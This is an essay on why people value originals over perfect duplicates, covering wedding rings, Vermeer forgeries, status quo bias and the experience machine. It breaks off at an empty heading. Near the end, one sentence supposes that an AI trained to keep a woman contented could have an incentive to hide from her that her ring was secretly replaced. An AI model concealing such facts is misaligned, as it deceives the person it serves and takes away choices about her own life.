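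Samuel Scheffler argues that to value a thing is partly to see oneself as having reasons to respond to it in certain ways, including by keeping it safe. A woman who would happily have her ring melted once an equally good one was ready values having a good ring, but she doesn't value that ring. Valuing also involves attachment, and people can't be attached to a replacement that doesn't exist yet, because they can only be attached to things they are acquainted with. If Scheffler is right, asking people to stop favoring what they already value means asking them to give up much of what valuing is, not just to correct an error in their reasoning.

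This is a strong reply to someone who treats resistance to replacement as an odd side effect of valuing. But as Quigley (2024) points out in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, it doesn't settle whether people ought to value things this way, since they might be better off with looser attachments. Quigley's answer draws on Cohen's idea of accepting the given. Someone who is always ready to trade up, even to a slightly better spouse, will probably never be content. That is a good reason to be the sort of person who forms attachments, but a weaker reason to refuse a perfect duplicate, because someone who was happy with either ring might be the most contented of all.

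Nebel objects that Scheffler's principle covers too little. He thinks people have some reason to preserve opera even if they don't care for it themselves, and to spare a great painting that nobody has noticed. He therefore proposes object-affecting conservatism, the principle that if something is worth caring about for its own sake and can fare well or badly, people have reason to preserve it when that is good for it. The principle applies most clearly to persons. Nebel is inclined to include sculptures and ecosystems, though he doesn't insist on it. Few people would think that a ring can fare badly. Even if it can, its good would be a reason not to melt it, but hardly a reason for one person to prefer wearing it.

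None of these principles depends on a hidden essence. Scheffler's principle fits a wedding ring best, because the owner's attachment is what matters, and it is no objection that opera lovers don't care about her ring.

Sass defends a version of value conservatism for things that belong to a shared heritage, such as cathedrals and war memorials. He suggests that the reason to preserve such a thing can be stronger than the reason to create it. Suppose the reason to build a cathedral has a strength of 90, and the reason to build a theme park has a strength of 95. A town with neither should build the theme park. But if the cathedral already stands, the reason to preserve it might have a strength of 98, and the town should not demolish it for the theme park. Sass attributes the difference to respect, since demolishing the cathedral would disrespect the town's heritage, while an unbuilt cathedral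 isn't yet part of that heritage.

A consequentialist can answer that people who want to keep the cathedral secretly think it is more valuable, whatever the example stipulates. Sass replies with two cases of regret. A manager who wept over an old office after moving into a slightly better one would seem odd. But if a painter turns a good painting into a great one by painting over it, it makes sense to mourn the good one. This is some evidence that people can regret more than lost value, though the consequentialist may reasonably ask whether all such regret is justified.

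### Is this just status quo bias?

*Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog post, argues that value conservatism may only be people's dislike of change turned into a respectable principle. Psychologists already know that people favor the existing state of affairs, so we would expect them to find value conservatism attractive even if it were false.

There is good evidence that people tend to prefer what they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study in which California electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of the customers with the less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and only 5.8% chose the reliable one. It is hard to believe that each group just happened to have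 the service that suited it. But Bostrom and Ord allow that someone who grows attached to a mug after receiving it, as in experiments on the endowment effect, need not be irrational.

They propose a test for detecting the bias, using the example of a safe technology that would raise human intelligence:

1. Find someone who thinks that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask her whether lowering it would have good consequences.
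3. If she thinks that lowering it would be bad too, she must believe that the present level is better than the levels just above and below it.
4. Intelligence could have had many different levels, and few of them can be best in this way. It would be a surprising coincidence if the present level were one of them.
5. She therefore owes an explanation. If she can't give one, she probably favors the present level just because it is the present level.

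A person can pass the test by citing the cost of switching. Americans might do better with the metric system, for example, but switching would be expensive. In an earlier paper, *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) argues that value conservatism offers another way to pass. Raising and lowering intelligence might both destroy something valuable that exists now, such as a way of life. If so, the opponent has a reason to resist either change without relying on a coincidence. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of greater intelligence might still outweigh the loss.

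Nebel doesn't claim that the status quo is always worth keeping. He imagines a genie who could switch Britain to driving on the right at no cost or risk, and accepts that many people would see no reason to refuse. He contrasts this with the biblical story of Job, who loses his children and later has ten more. Even if the new family is just as good, Job has reason to wish his first children had lived. The difference is that children are worth preserving, whereas a traffic rule is only useful.

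But Nebel acknowledges that he has not defended value conservatism itself. He shows that favoring the status quo is sometimes rational if the principle is true, which won't persuade someone who thinks the principle is a product of status quo bias.

Mirrored Histories, a case Quigley takes from a paper by O'Brien, might help by removing ordinary attachments. In one history of the universe, a valuable object has always existed but ceases to exist forever at a certain moment. In the other, the same object begins to exist at that moment and lasts forever. It exists for an infinite time in both, but only one history includes a loss. O'Brien also removes self-interest by supposing that the person choosing would live alongside the object in either case. If people still prefer the history without the loss, that supports the idea that destroying valuable things is bad in itself.

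Quigley grants that the case may isolate a real intuition, but finds it too abstract to explain how strongly people feel about ordinary things. Someone who saw no difference between the two histories wouldn't seem unreasonable. The case also does little to explain why an owner prefers the original ring, because it concerns whether destruction is bad, and the owner would prefer the original even if both rings were going to last forever.

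The blog post also presents a dilemma about how to count the harm of replacement. If each replacement does a fixed amount of harm, a large enough gain will outweigh it, so if the harm is 1,000 units, parents should exchange their child for one who would be 1,500 units happier. If the harm instead continues for as long as the original would have lasted, a long series of replacements could produce a blissful world that still counts as worse than the first one. A commenter replied that sensible conservatives accept that large gains can justify replacement. Cohen holds this position too, though it is much easier to accept for statues than for children. The ring's owner can also accept it, since she could sell the ring to pay for her daughter's operation without having valued it any less.

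She can also answer the charge of status quo bias more directly. Nebel suggests asking whether a person would still prefer a thing if she learned that it was not the status quo. The Americans and Indians who valued a moon rock above its copy owned neither, so they weren't favoring what they already had. The same is true of people who queue to see the Gettysburg Address.

Suppose a thief steals the ring, and the owner wears a perfect duplicate for a year before the police find the original. If she simply favored the status quo, she would keep the duplicate. She will probably want the original back, and she should if she cares about the wedding. Nebel gives a similar example about a lost work by Aristotle, the second book of the *Poetics*. If scholars had a forgery by the medieval philosopher Averroes, and could recover Aristotle's text only by destroying the forgery, Nebel thinks they would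 have reason to do so. Cohen's principle favors keeping the forgery, because it is the one that currently exists.

Quigley expects attachment to a lost thing to fade as people grow familiar with its replacement. If the police took twenty years to find the ring, the owner might hesitate, because by then she would have worn the duplicate for much of her marriage.

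## Is an original artwork better than a copy no one can tell apart?

The ring's owner can prefer the original without claiming that it looks better. An art lover's preference is harder to justify, because people usually say they admire a painting for how it looks. If a copy looks the same, what does the original have that the copy lacks? Philosophers of art have mostly approached this question through forgery, and their favorite example is the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren.

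### Van Meegeren's Vermeers

Van Meegeren tried to make a career as a painter after the First World War, but critics thought little of him. In *Artistic Crimes*, Dutton describes his plan for revenge, which was to forge a Vermeer, wait for the critics to praise it, and then reveal that he had painted it. *Mieux que l'original* (Keazor, 2013) reports that he began in 1931 by looking for recipes that would make fresh colors seem old. He chose Vermeer partly because collectors prized him and partly because one period of Vermeer's career was still obscure. Van Meegeren crushed his own lapis lazuli, collected old canvases and worked out how to crack the paint convincingly. He used only badger-hair brushes, in case a modern bristle stuck in the paint and gave him away.

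In 1937 the Boymans Museum in Rotterdam unveiled van Meegeren's forgery *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*. Abraham Bredius, a leading authority on Dutch painting, called it Vermeer's masterpiece and "every inch a Vermeer". The painting made van Meegeren so much money that he kept quiet and painted more forgeries, which he sold through go-betweens who invented stories about lost pictures. Hermann Göring gave 137 artworks for the forgery *The Woman Taken in Adultery*, according to The American Scholar's *The Faux Arts*.

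After the war, investigators hunting for collaborators arrested van Meegeren over that sale. New Statesman (2021) reports that after six weeks in jail he said he had painted the picture himself, along with several other supposed Vermeers. Nobody believed him, so he began a new picture to demonstrate his methods. He received a one-year sentence for forgery and died of a heart attack in December 1947. Some critics doubted his confession for years, until tests on lead and radium in the paint confirmed it.

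People now find it hard to see how the forged Vermeers fooled experts. Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, mentions limp hands, light that comes from no consistent source, and hollow eyes that suit a photograph of a 1930s film star better than a Vermeer. She thinks the modern look helped the forgeries succeed, because critics liked it without noticing that it belonged to their own period. So the critics were responding to something visible in the paintings, not simply to a famous name, but they misunderstood where it came from.

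Van Meegeren's forgeries are an imperfect guide to perfect duplicates, because he didn't copy existing Vermeers and experts can now tell his pictures from real ones. For a stricter test, suppose a museum copies a genuine Vermeer molecule for molecule and hangs the two side by side with honest labels. Real copies have come fairly close to this. The Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York owns a fifteenth-century copy of a painting by Rogier van der Weyden, and scholars needed technology to determine which was the original.

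### Snobbery and originality

The writer Arthur Koestler thought that preferring an original to a copy no one can tell apart from it was confused at best and snobbish at worst. He argued that who made a picture has no bearing on its aesthetic merits. He criticized, among others, buyers who pay a fortune for a Picasso drawing but have no interest in a reproduction they can't tell from it.

Koestler's argument is stronger in the case of the museum's Vermeer than in the case of van Meegeren's critics, who could have found visible differences if they had looked harder. But calling someone a snob is a claim about his motives. A snob wants the original because of how it makes him look to other people, and would lose interest if they stopped caring about it. Someone who prefers the original even when she sees it by herself and never mentions it to anyone is not a snob. She may still be confused,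 but Koestler can show that only by assuming that nothing except what people can see in a picture should affect how they value it as art.

The philosopher Alfred Lessing agreed in 1965 that being a forgery is not an aesthetic fault. In Irvin's account, Lessing thought forgeries instead lack originality, by which he meant the novelty and achievement of an artist's or a school's whole output, judged against its own time. Painting like Vermeer was an achievement in the seventeenth century but added nothing new in the twentieth. Lessing also thought that a forgery lacks integrity because its style doesn't fit its date. Irvin replies that if Georges Braque had passed off his own Cubist pictures as Picasso's, the style would have fitted the date and they would still have been forgeries.

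The museum's duplicate isn't original in Lessing's sense either, since the machine invented nothing. But this is a weak reason to prefer the other canvas. Vermeer's contribution to the history of painting was a way of composing and lighting a picture, and anyone can see it equally well in both canvases. If a fire destroyed either one, his contribution would be just as great. Marsh and Hick (2014), in *Beliefs about Experiencing and Destroying Art*, list Lessing among the philosophers who suggest that a replica that people would appreciate no differently from the original is a genuine instance of the work, as each accurate copy of a novel is.

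### Learning to see a difference

Nelson Goodman's argument, from 1968, starts with a viewer who has an original and a forgery in front of her. Laboratory tests have established which is which, but she can't see any difference. Goodman thought there was already an aesthetic difference between them for her, for three reasons:

1. Her knowledge is evidence that there may be a difference she can learn to see.
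2. It makes looking at the pictures now a kind of training for seeing that difference.
3. It changes what she should look for and compare, and so changes her experience of each picture.

Something like this happened with van Meegeren, whose forgeries experts accepted as Vermeers and then used as part of the standard for judging new discoveries. Dutton thinks each forgery helped the next one pass, even as they drifted further from Vermeer. Once experts removed van Meegeren's work from the comparison, the differences became obvious even to amateurs. Goodman concluded only that knowing the difference affects how people look at pictures, not that originals are better.

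There is no difference to find between the original and the museum's duplicate, so a viewer gains nothing by training to see one. Goodman's answer was that people could prove two pictures will always look alike only by some means other than looking. He therefore thought that, even with such a proof, whether the pictures differ aesthetically would depend on more than what people can see.

The philosopher Robert Hopkins, in *Aesthetics, Experience & Discrimination*, argues that this answer fails. A critic can accept everything Goodman said about the first viewer and still hold that two pictures differ aesthetically only if somebody could eventually learn to tell them apart. That position is consistent, seems to follow from Goodman's own reasoning, and implies that perfect duplicates do not differ aesthetically. Goodman's advice remains sensible for real copies, since nobody can be certain that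 a copy is perfect. But that uncertainty would give a viewer who knew the copy was perfect no reason to prefer the original.

*Categories of Art*, a 1970 paper by Kendall Walton, argues that identical things can also differ because what people see in a work depends partly on the category they put it in. Walton imagined a society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas", which have the colors and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but stick out from the wall like relief maps. People there would see Picasso's picture as an unusually flat guernica. Compared with the bulging ones, it might seem cold or restful to them, where we find it violent.

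Hopkins applies this to duplicates. Picasso's painting and the flattest possible guernica could match molecule for molecule and still look different to someone who knew which was which. But a change in experience doesn't always teach people about the work. A comedian can make people hear silly English sentences in an Italian aria without teaching them anything about the aria. Hopkins therefore needs a way to tell which experience is right, and he proposes that it is the one that fits the facts about the work. For example, it is right to see a picture as groundbreaking if it broke new ground. He admits he has not proved that people can see originality in a picture rather than just know about it.

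If Hopkins is right, two indistinguishable pictures can differ aesthetically, but it is less clear that the museum's two Vermeers do. To understand how the duplicate works as a picture, a visitor would compare it with other seventeenth-century Dutch paintings, as students do when they look at a slide, and she would make the same comparisons for the original. She could instead compare the duplicate with other machine-made copies and might find it astonishingly accurate, but then she would be admiring the machine rather than the picture.

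### Does the copy share the achievement?

Dutton focuses on what the artist did. He imagines Smith, who is thrilled by a recording of Liszt's very difficult *Transcendental Etudes* until a friend tells him that the pianist played at practice speed and engineers sped up the tape. Smith loses his enthusiasm, although the sound is the same. Koestler would have to call Smith snobbish or confused. Dutton thinks the reaction is reasonable, because Smith had admired the pianist for playing that fast, which the pianist had not done.

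Dutton argues that all art, including painting, involves performance. Painters in fifteenth-century Italy had to give the Virgin a red robe and a blue cloak, which are difficult colors to harmonize. Ghirlandaio made the cloak smaller and grayer, while Filippino Lippi covered the robe with the cloak. A viewer who doesn't know the rule can enjoy the colors but can't appreciate how the painters solved the problem. Dutton concludes that the fault in a forgery is that it misrepresents an achievement. *Emmaus* seemed to be the work of a seventeenth-century master but was a skillful twentieth-century imitation, which is a different kind of achievement.

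Newman and Bloom's experiment with the two paintings of a covered bridge suggests that ordinary viewers care about this too. But Irvin doubts that a harder feat always makes a better work. She imagines a painter who is losing her sight and works through a small magnifying glass, holding the rest of the canvas in memory. If two parts of the picture clash in style, viewers may blame her less because of her eyesight, but Irvin thinks the clash is still a flaw in the picture.

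The honest duplicate misrepresents nothing, so Dutton's complaint about forgeries doesn't apply to it. He could still say that Vermeer's performance produced the original and a machine produced the duplicate, but his own example makes this a weak reason to think that viewers of the duplicate miss anything. Smith was listening to a recording, and if the engineers had left the tape alone, he would have been right to admire the pianist, even though a factory made the disc. If a faithful recording lets a listener appreciate what a pianist did, a perfect duplicate should let a viewer appreciate what Vermeer did.

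Greg Currie, who raised the objection about Picasso's brush, also treats artworks as achievements in his 1989 book *An Ontology of Art*. But Marsh and Hick place him with Lessing among those who would accept an exact replica as a genuine instance of the work. So someone can believe that achievement is what matters in art and still have no preference between an original and an exact copy.

Irvin argues that an undetected forgery distorts people's understanding of other works. Van Meegeren forged Vermeer, Frans Hals and Pieter de Hooch, so the three painters would have seemed to share features that were really van Meegeren's. A perfect duplicate of a Vermeer adds no features of the copyist's, so this objection doesn't apply to it either.

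Marsh and Hick asked 62 ordinary people to imagine being a villain who wants to stop anyone from ever experiencing a particular artwork again. For the *Mona Lisa* and Michelangelo's *David*, only about 10% thought destroying the original would be enough, and about half thought the villain would also have to erase people's memories. In a second experiment, with 32 people, nearly everyone said that a novel or piece of music would still exist after its original manuscript was gone. Far fewer said that a painting or sculpture would still exist after the loss of its original. The samples were small, but many people apparently believe that a painting can cease to exist and still leave something of itself for others to experience. That makes sense if they would mourn the painting mainly as a historical object.

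### What a label can change

Philosophers have relied on imagined viewers, but psychologists and neuroscientists have tested real ones by varying what they tell them about a picture. In 2011 Huang and colleagues put people in a brain scanner, showed them portraits by or in the manner of Rembrandt, and told them aloud that each was or wasn't authentic. Matthes (2012), in *The Value of Authenticity and Irreplaceability*, reports that people showed a characteristic response to pictures they believed were authentic, whether or not Rembrandt had painted them. Andrew Parker, who worked on the study, writes in *Revealing Rembrandt* (2014) that the response depended on brain regions that process images working together with regions involved in making decisions.

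This fits Goodman's suggestion that people look differently at a picture once they know it is a fake, but it can't establish whether they should. A false label would affect a snob, a careful student of Rembrandt and someone moved by the past, and all three would presumably have some distinctive brain activity, whether or not their reasons for caring about originals were good.

People tend to find paintings, music and choreography less beautiful when they think AI produced them, according to a 2025 review, *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*. *Where does the bias begin?* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect using only AI-made pictures that people could not reliably tell apart from human paintings. In the first experiment, 65 people saw pairs of pictures, one labeled as human work and the other as AI work. On a seven-point scale, the same pictures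 averaged 5.29 with the human label and 4.87 with the AI label. The difference was 0.42 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is small to medium.

In a second experiment, with 126 students, some saw each picture for half a second while holding a four-digit number in memory, and rated it on first impressions. The others looked for at least five seconds and considered what the picture might mean. The label made little difference to the hurried group (d = 0.10) and much more to the reflective one (d = 0.41). The groups differed in viewing time, distraction and instructions, so it isn't clear which mattered. Still, the result suggests most of the effect comes from thinking about the picture rather than from an instant dislike.

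Dutton would expect this, and it fits Dolese's idea that viewers look for a human performance behind a work. A third experiment is harder to explain this way, because reading a short description of a picture's mood and possible meaning narrowed the gap between the labels, even though the description never mentioned a maker. Perhaps it gave viewers what they would otherwise have looked for in an artist's intentions. Wang and colleagues call the gap a bias, but they also acknowledge that people may rate AI pictures lower because they worry about artists' jobs or the use of artists' work as training data. People who do this aren't necessarily making a mistake, though it is odd to protest through a rating of how much they like a picture.

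### Is authenticity an agreed fiction?

In *Artificial Authenticity*, law professor Adler (2023) argues that prices in the art market depend on a norm of authenticity that is often arbitrary and "ultimately a mutually agreed upon fiction". Her opening example is a neon sculpture of the word "America" by Glenn Ligon. The Whitney Museum in New York wanted it for a 2011 exhibition, but it belonged to the Tate Modern in London and ran on British voltage. At Ligon's suggestion, the Brooklyn company that had made the original for him made another. The Whitney gave the copy the original's title and date and described it as on loan from the Tate, with the words "exhibition copy" in the wall text. The Tate took its own sculpture off display, and the copy was presumably destroyed when the exhibition closed.

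One of Ligon's paintings sold for nearly $4 million in 2014. Adler says a perfect copy of the neon sculpture, from the same Brooklyn workshop, would be worth only as much as a neon sign. The Tate's original would presumably sell for far more, and neither the artist's touch nor his skill with glass could explain the difference, because the same company made both.

The example is good evidence that agreement decides which of two neon signs counts as the real one, but weaker evidence that it decides which paintings are Vermeers. Dealers can agree on what to call authentic, but they can't make it true that Vermeer painted *Emmaus*, and the tests on its paint would have given the same result whatever the market believed. People do settle by agreement how much to pay for a canvas because Vermeer painted it. That doesn't make the price a mistake, just as it isn't a mistake to want a banknote, which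 is worth more than its paper only because people agree that it is.

### Beauty, history and price

Some philosophers, including Tomas Kulka, separate a picture's aesthetic value, which people judge by looking, from its artistic value, which depends on its place in art history. Irvin thinks Walton's argument makes this division hard to maintain, because what people see depends on the history they know. The possible reasons for choosing between the museum's two canvases are easier to separate.

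Suppose a visitor has time to see only one. Either will do if she wants to enjoy the colors or study how Vermeer painted light, but she needs the original if she wants to stand in front of the canvas he worked on. That reason depends on the painting's history, as does the thrill Korsmeyer describes. A dealer who wants the original only because it will sell for more should stop preferring it if that changes.

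People can also be wrong about which reason they are acting on. Suppose the museum switches the labels, and the visitor now admires the duplicate. If she says its colors glow in a way no copy's could, she is mistaken by her own standards, because the other canvas has the same colors. Her preference is then a bias in the strict sense. If she says she is moved because Vermeer painted this canvas, her belief is false only because the museum misled her. Once she learns the truth, she can walk over to the other canvas and still care about the same thing.

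## Is someone harmed by a swap they never discover?

A museum visitor who learns that a switch led her to admire the wrong Vermeer can walk over to the right one, but the ring's owner may never get that chance. Suppose she leaves her ring with a jeweler, who accidentally melts it, makes a perfect duplicate from an earlier scan and gives her that without telling her. She wears it happily for the rest of her life, and nobody else ever finds out. Is she worse off than if he had returned the original?

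The answer depends on what makes a life good for the person living it. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, by Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, sorts the main theories of well-being into hedonism, desire satisfaction and objectivism. According to hedonism, a life is good for someone to the extent that its pleasures outweigh its pains. On this view, the jeweler hasn't harmed the owner, because the duplicate gives her the same pleasure the original would have.

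According to desire-satisfaction theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. In the standard version, this only requires that the thing she wants actually happens, whether or not she knows it. The owner wants to wear the ring from her wedding. After the swap she wears a copy instead, so on this view she is worse off.

This verdict depends on why she wants the ring. If she wants it only because she thinks it contains something of her husband's touch, the jeweler hasn't taken that from her, because the original never contained it. She also wanted the ring itself, but only because of her mistake, and most philosophers who hold this kind of theory don't count desires that rest on a mistake. Bronsteen and colleagues describe a thirsty person who reaches for a glass of liquid soap, thinking it is lemonade. Drinking it would not make that person better off. So the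 swap harms an owner who values the ring for its history, but not one who values it only for its supposed essence.

Objectivists think some things are good for people regardless of how they feel or what they want. *'Wellbeing', 'welfare', 'utility' and 'quality of life'* (Griffin, 1998) gives a list of such things that includes happiness, knowledge, accomplishment and personal relations. The owner's happiness and marriage are as good as before, but she now has a false belief about something she cares about. The harm seems small unless the list also includes a connection to one's own past.

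### Which desires count?

Parfit used an example about a stranger on a train to show that desire-satisfaction theories need some limit. A traveler meets a man who apparently has a fatal disease, and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and the man is later cured without the traveler's knowledge. If getting what we want always makes us better off, the cure improves the traveler's life, which Parfit found implausible. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* discusses this example alongside an odder one from Shelly Kagan, in which someone wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, and it is.

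One way to exclude these desires is to adopt the experience requirement, the principle that something can affect a person's well-being only if it affects her experience. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, traces the phrase to James Griffin's 1986 book *Well-Being*. People who accept the requirement need not be hedonists. Willem van der Deijl, for example, proposes an account on which novelty, compassion and aesthetic value in someone's experience matter as well as pleasure, and the swap changes none of these.

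Griffin thinks there are other ways to exclude the unwanted desires. He wants people in the twenty-fifth century to flourish, but thinks their flourishing wouldn't make his own life better because it doesn't come under any heading on the list of things that enhance a life. A desire theorist could instead count only desires about a person's own life. That would exclude desires about the stranger's health and the number of atoms, but not the owner's desire to wear the ring from her wedding. So Parfit's example is a good reason to limit which desires count, but not to count only those whose fulfillment a person can feel.

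*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* proposes that fulfilling a desire benefits someone only while she is aware that it is fulfilled. On this view, an undiscovered swap can still harm the ring's owner by ending that benefit, because a person can be aware only of what is true. She knew she was wearing her wedding ring before the visit to the jeweler, but now she only thinks she is, even though nothing feels different.

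The blog post *Veridical Enjoyment* (2005) similarly suggests that even if only experiences matter, it could still matter whether they correspond to reality. The owner's pleasure in wearing "the ring from my wedding" corresponded to reality before the swap and doesn't now. The experience requirement therefore rules out harm only if it concerns how experiences feel.

| View of well-being | Is the owner worse off? |
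|---|---|
| Hedonism | No |
| Desire satisfaction | Yes, if she wants the ring for its history |
| Desire satisfaction with awareness | Yes, because she no longer knows that she has it |
| Objective list | Perhaps a little, because she has a false belief |
| Experience requirement, if only feelings count | No |

### Nozick's experience machine

The most famous imaginary case that philosophers use to test such theories is one Robert Nozick published in 1974. In it, neuropsychologists can put you in a tank and stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You can choose your experiences in advance, and you won't remember that they come from a machine. Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life.

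Nozick expected people to refuse. *The Experience Machine And Psychiatric Drugs* summarizes his reasons: people want to do things, not just experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. If he was right, people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

Most people do refuse. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's case to 79 students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. But their reasons were often irrelevant. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused ignored part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Some cited responsibilities to other people, although the question was only about what was good for themselves. A 2018 study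 by Guido Löhr found that professional philosophers made mistakes like these about as often as anyone else.

In 2010, Felipe De Brigard tested whether people were simply attached to the life they already had. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, he asked undergraduates to imagine that a man comes to the door, tells them their whole life so far has been a computer program, and offers to unplug them. When the students heard nothing about their real life, 54% chose to return to it. When they heard that they were really in a maximum-security prison, 13% did, and when they heard that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% did.

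De Brigard concluded that people favor the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. His 2025 chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still cites status quo bias, along with risk aversion, as a challenge to Nozick. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Nozick's case with the 13% who chose to leave the machine when their real life was in prison, but prison is a good reason to stay even for someone who values reality. A fairer comparison is the 54% who chose to leave when told nothing about their real life. That is still well below the 84% who refused to plug in, though each of De Brigard's groups had only 24 students and the 84% comes from a different researcher's survey.

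Reversing the choice also doesn't remove status quo bias, because it makes the machine the status quo. Weijers tried to avoid this with a story about a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened there. He must now choose the machine or reality for good, and he won't remember choosing. Of 82 students, about 55% said the machine would be best for him. Weijers concluded that this version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

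The figure for Boris is about 40 percentage points higher than for Nozick's original case. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes only about 12 of those points to balancing the status quo, another 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 16 to removing other distractions.

In the same talk, Weijers reported newer online surveys of Americans. In one group of 140 people, 42% said it would be best for them to enter a machine where they would meet enhanced versions of the people they loved. A second group of 101 people read that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, so they would never see them again whether they entered a machine or not. In that group, 68% said they should enter.

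Weijers takes this to mean that much of the value people place on reality is value they place on their relationships. But those relationships are with particular people. In both surveys, the machine offered improved copies of friends and relatives, and people were much more willing to accept the copies when they could no longer have the originals. That looks like a preference for originals, although for original people rather than rings.

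In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29% of participants accepted an experience machine, while 53% accepted a pill that would improve their feelings without changing what they perceived. This fits Nozick's view, because someone who takes the pill stays in touch with the world. However, a pill is more familiar and less frightening than the machine, so the difference doesn't show how much people care about reality.

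In 2021, Kelly Inglis asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces constant pleasure. Only 5.3% thought it was a good future. This is further evidence that people want more than pleasure. But the machine does not simulate a life, so we can infer little from the result about whether a convincing illusion is as good as the real thing.

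### Deceived, and just as happy

In most of these experiments, people had to weigh reality against extra pleasure. The ring's owner would be equally happy with either ring, so Kagan's example of a deceived businessman is closer to her situation. One man is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. Another man's life feels exactly the same, but everyone around him is pretending for personal gain. Most people think the first man has the better life, but a hedonist has to say the two lives are equally good for the men living them.

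Rowland tested a similar comparison in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) by rewriting the story about Boris so that he would be equally happy in the machine and in reality. Of 81 people, 73 said he should choose reality. Participants could not answer that the two options were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a serious flaw. But Rowland asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference. People who thought the options were equal should also have split roughly evenly between them.

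A better objection is that Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality, so even someone almost certain that only pleasure matters should choose it, in case reality matters too. Rowland's result therefore can't show how much people value reality. It does suggest that if the jeweler still has both rings and nothing to gain from a swap, even a small chance that the duplicate would make his customer worse off is a reason to return the original.

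People may also judge the deceived businessman's life to be worse for reasons unrelated to his well-being. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that these people are partly making a moral judgment, because a man with real achievements contributes more to the world. In a talk on the example, Weijers (2017) asks whether deception is bad for someone in itself or only because it usually leads to bad experiences. In ordinary life, a man whose wife and friends despise him will probably find out, and that expectation is hard to set aside.

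Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, asked people to rate the life of a man who is cheerful and satisfied but doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated his life both before and after learning this fact about him. His feelings affected their ratings far more than the facts he didn't know, even when the question was whether he had a good life. Those facts did have some influence, more on ratings of whether he had a "good life" than on ratings of whether he was "happy".

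Bronsteen and colleagues also found that people gave happiness the most weight when judging a life, but gave some weight to achievement and to whether someone got what he wanted. Their main example was a painter called Richard, who in one version had wanted to be an athlete instead. Richard obviously knew he wasn't an athlete, so the result doesn't establish whether people think an undiscovered disappointment makes a life worse.

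Many people may have no settled view. Weijers says that people without philosophical training answer confidently when he asks whether an event they never feel can make their lives worse. They then often contradict themselves when he asks about an insult behind their backs.

### What has the owner lost?

Someone who denies that the swap harms the owner can argue that her life goes on exactly as it would have. She has the same thoughts, feelings, conversations and marriage. She twists the ring when she is nervous and eventually leaves it to her daughter. *Veridical Enjoyment* describes a way to admit that something has gone wrong without calling it harm. On this view, how good a life is may depend on outside facts, but a person's well-being depends only on what actually affects her. The melting of the original ring may therefore make the owner's life less good without making her worse off.

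The owner's defender can reply that what she cared about is gone, and that her thoughts are unchanged only because she doesn't know about the furnace. She wanted to keep the ring, not to have the feeling of keeping it. If she wanted only the feeling, she wouldn't object if the jeweler told her his plan in advance and offered to erase her memory of the conversation.

Suppose someone secretly destroys a woman's ring and replaces it with a perfect copy, and she finds out ten years later. The discovery will upset her because she lost her ring ten years ago. The philosopher Thomas Nagel similarly thought that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because the betrayal was already bad for them.

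This reply shows that the owner cares about more than her experiences, but a hedonist can accept that, because people want many things for reasons other than their own good. Hawkins says she would refuse the experience machine because she would never learn what happened to the people she loves, and she would want to know even if knowing were bad for her. The owner's wish to keep her ring could also be a wish for something other than her own good. If so, frustrating it would not make her worse off, even though keeping the ring matters to her.

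But her wish is more closely tied to her own good than a traveler's wish that a stranger will recover. It concerns her own marriage, and if she learned of the swap, she would see it as her loss. That is a fairly good reason to say that the swap harms her. The harm is probably small, because the duplicate still comforts her and reminds her of her husband.

### A wrong without a harm

Even someone who thinks the owner is no worse off can say that the jeweler has wronged her. The ring belonged to her, and she trusted him with it. He should have told her he had melted it, so that she could ask for compensation, accept a duplicate or go without a ring. Instead, he deceived her by handing back a duplicate as if it were her ring, which took that choice away. A neighbor who secretly reads her diary and puts it back has also wronged her, even if she never feels any effect.

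This makes intuitions about the swap harder to interpret. People do not reliably keep questions about morality apart from questions about well-being, so someone who feels that the owner is worse off may be reacting to the jeweler's lie. A version of the story without the lie would help. Suppose the original and the duplicate both roll off the workbench, and the jeweler picks up the wrong one by mistake. If people still think the owner has lost something, a lie can't explain why.

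A kind motive does not remove the wrong either. If her husband loses the ring and secretly replaces it to spare her feelings, he is still deciding for her what she may know about her own marriage. An AI trained to keep her contented could have an incentive to hide such a swap from her too.

She could also agree to a secret swap in advance, perhaps by telling her husband that if he ever loses the ring, he should buy her a duplicate and never mention it. If he does this, he has not betrayed her. A hedonist would say he has spared her grief without making her worse off. A desire theorist can agree that he did the right thing, but would add that she has still lost her ring.

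## Would the preference survive full information and reflection?

Philosophers who discount desires that rest on a mistake usually test for one by idealization, which here means asking what the ring's owner would want if she knew the facts and thought clearly. Different versions of this test can lead to different advice for her.

### Five versions of the better-informed self

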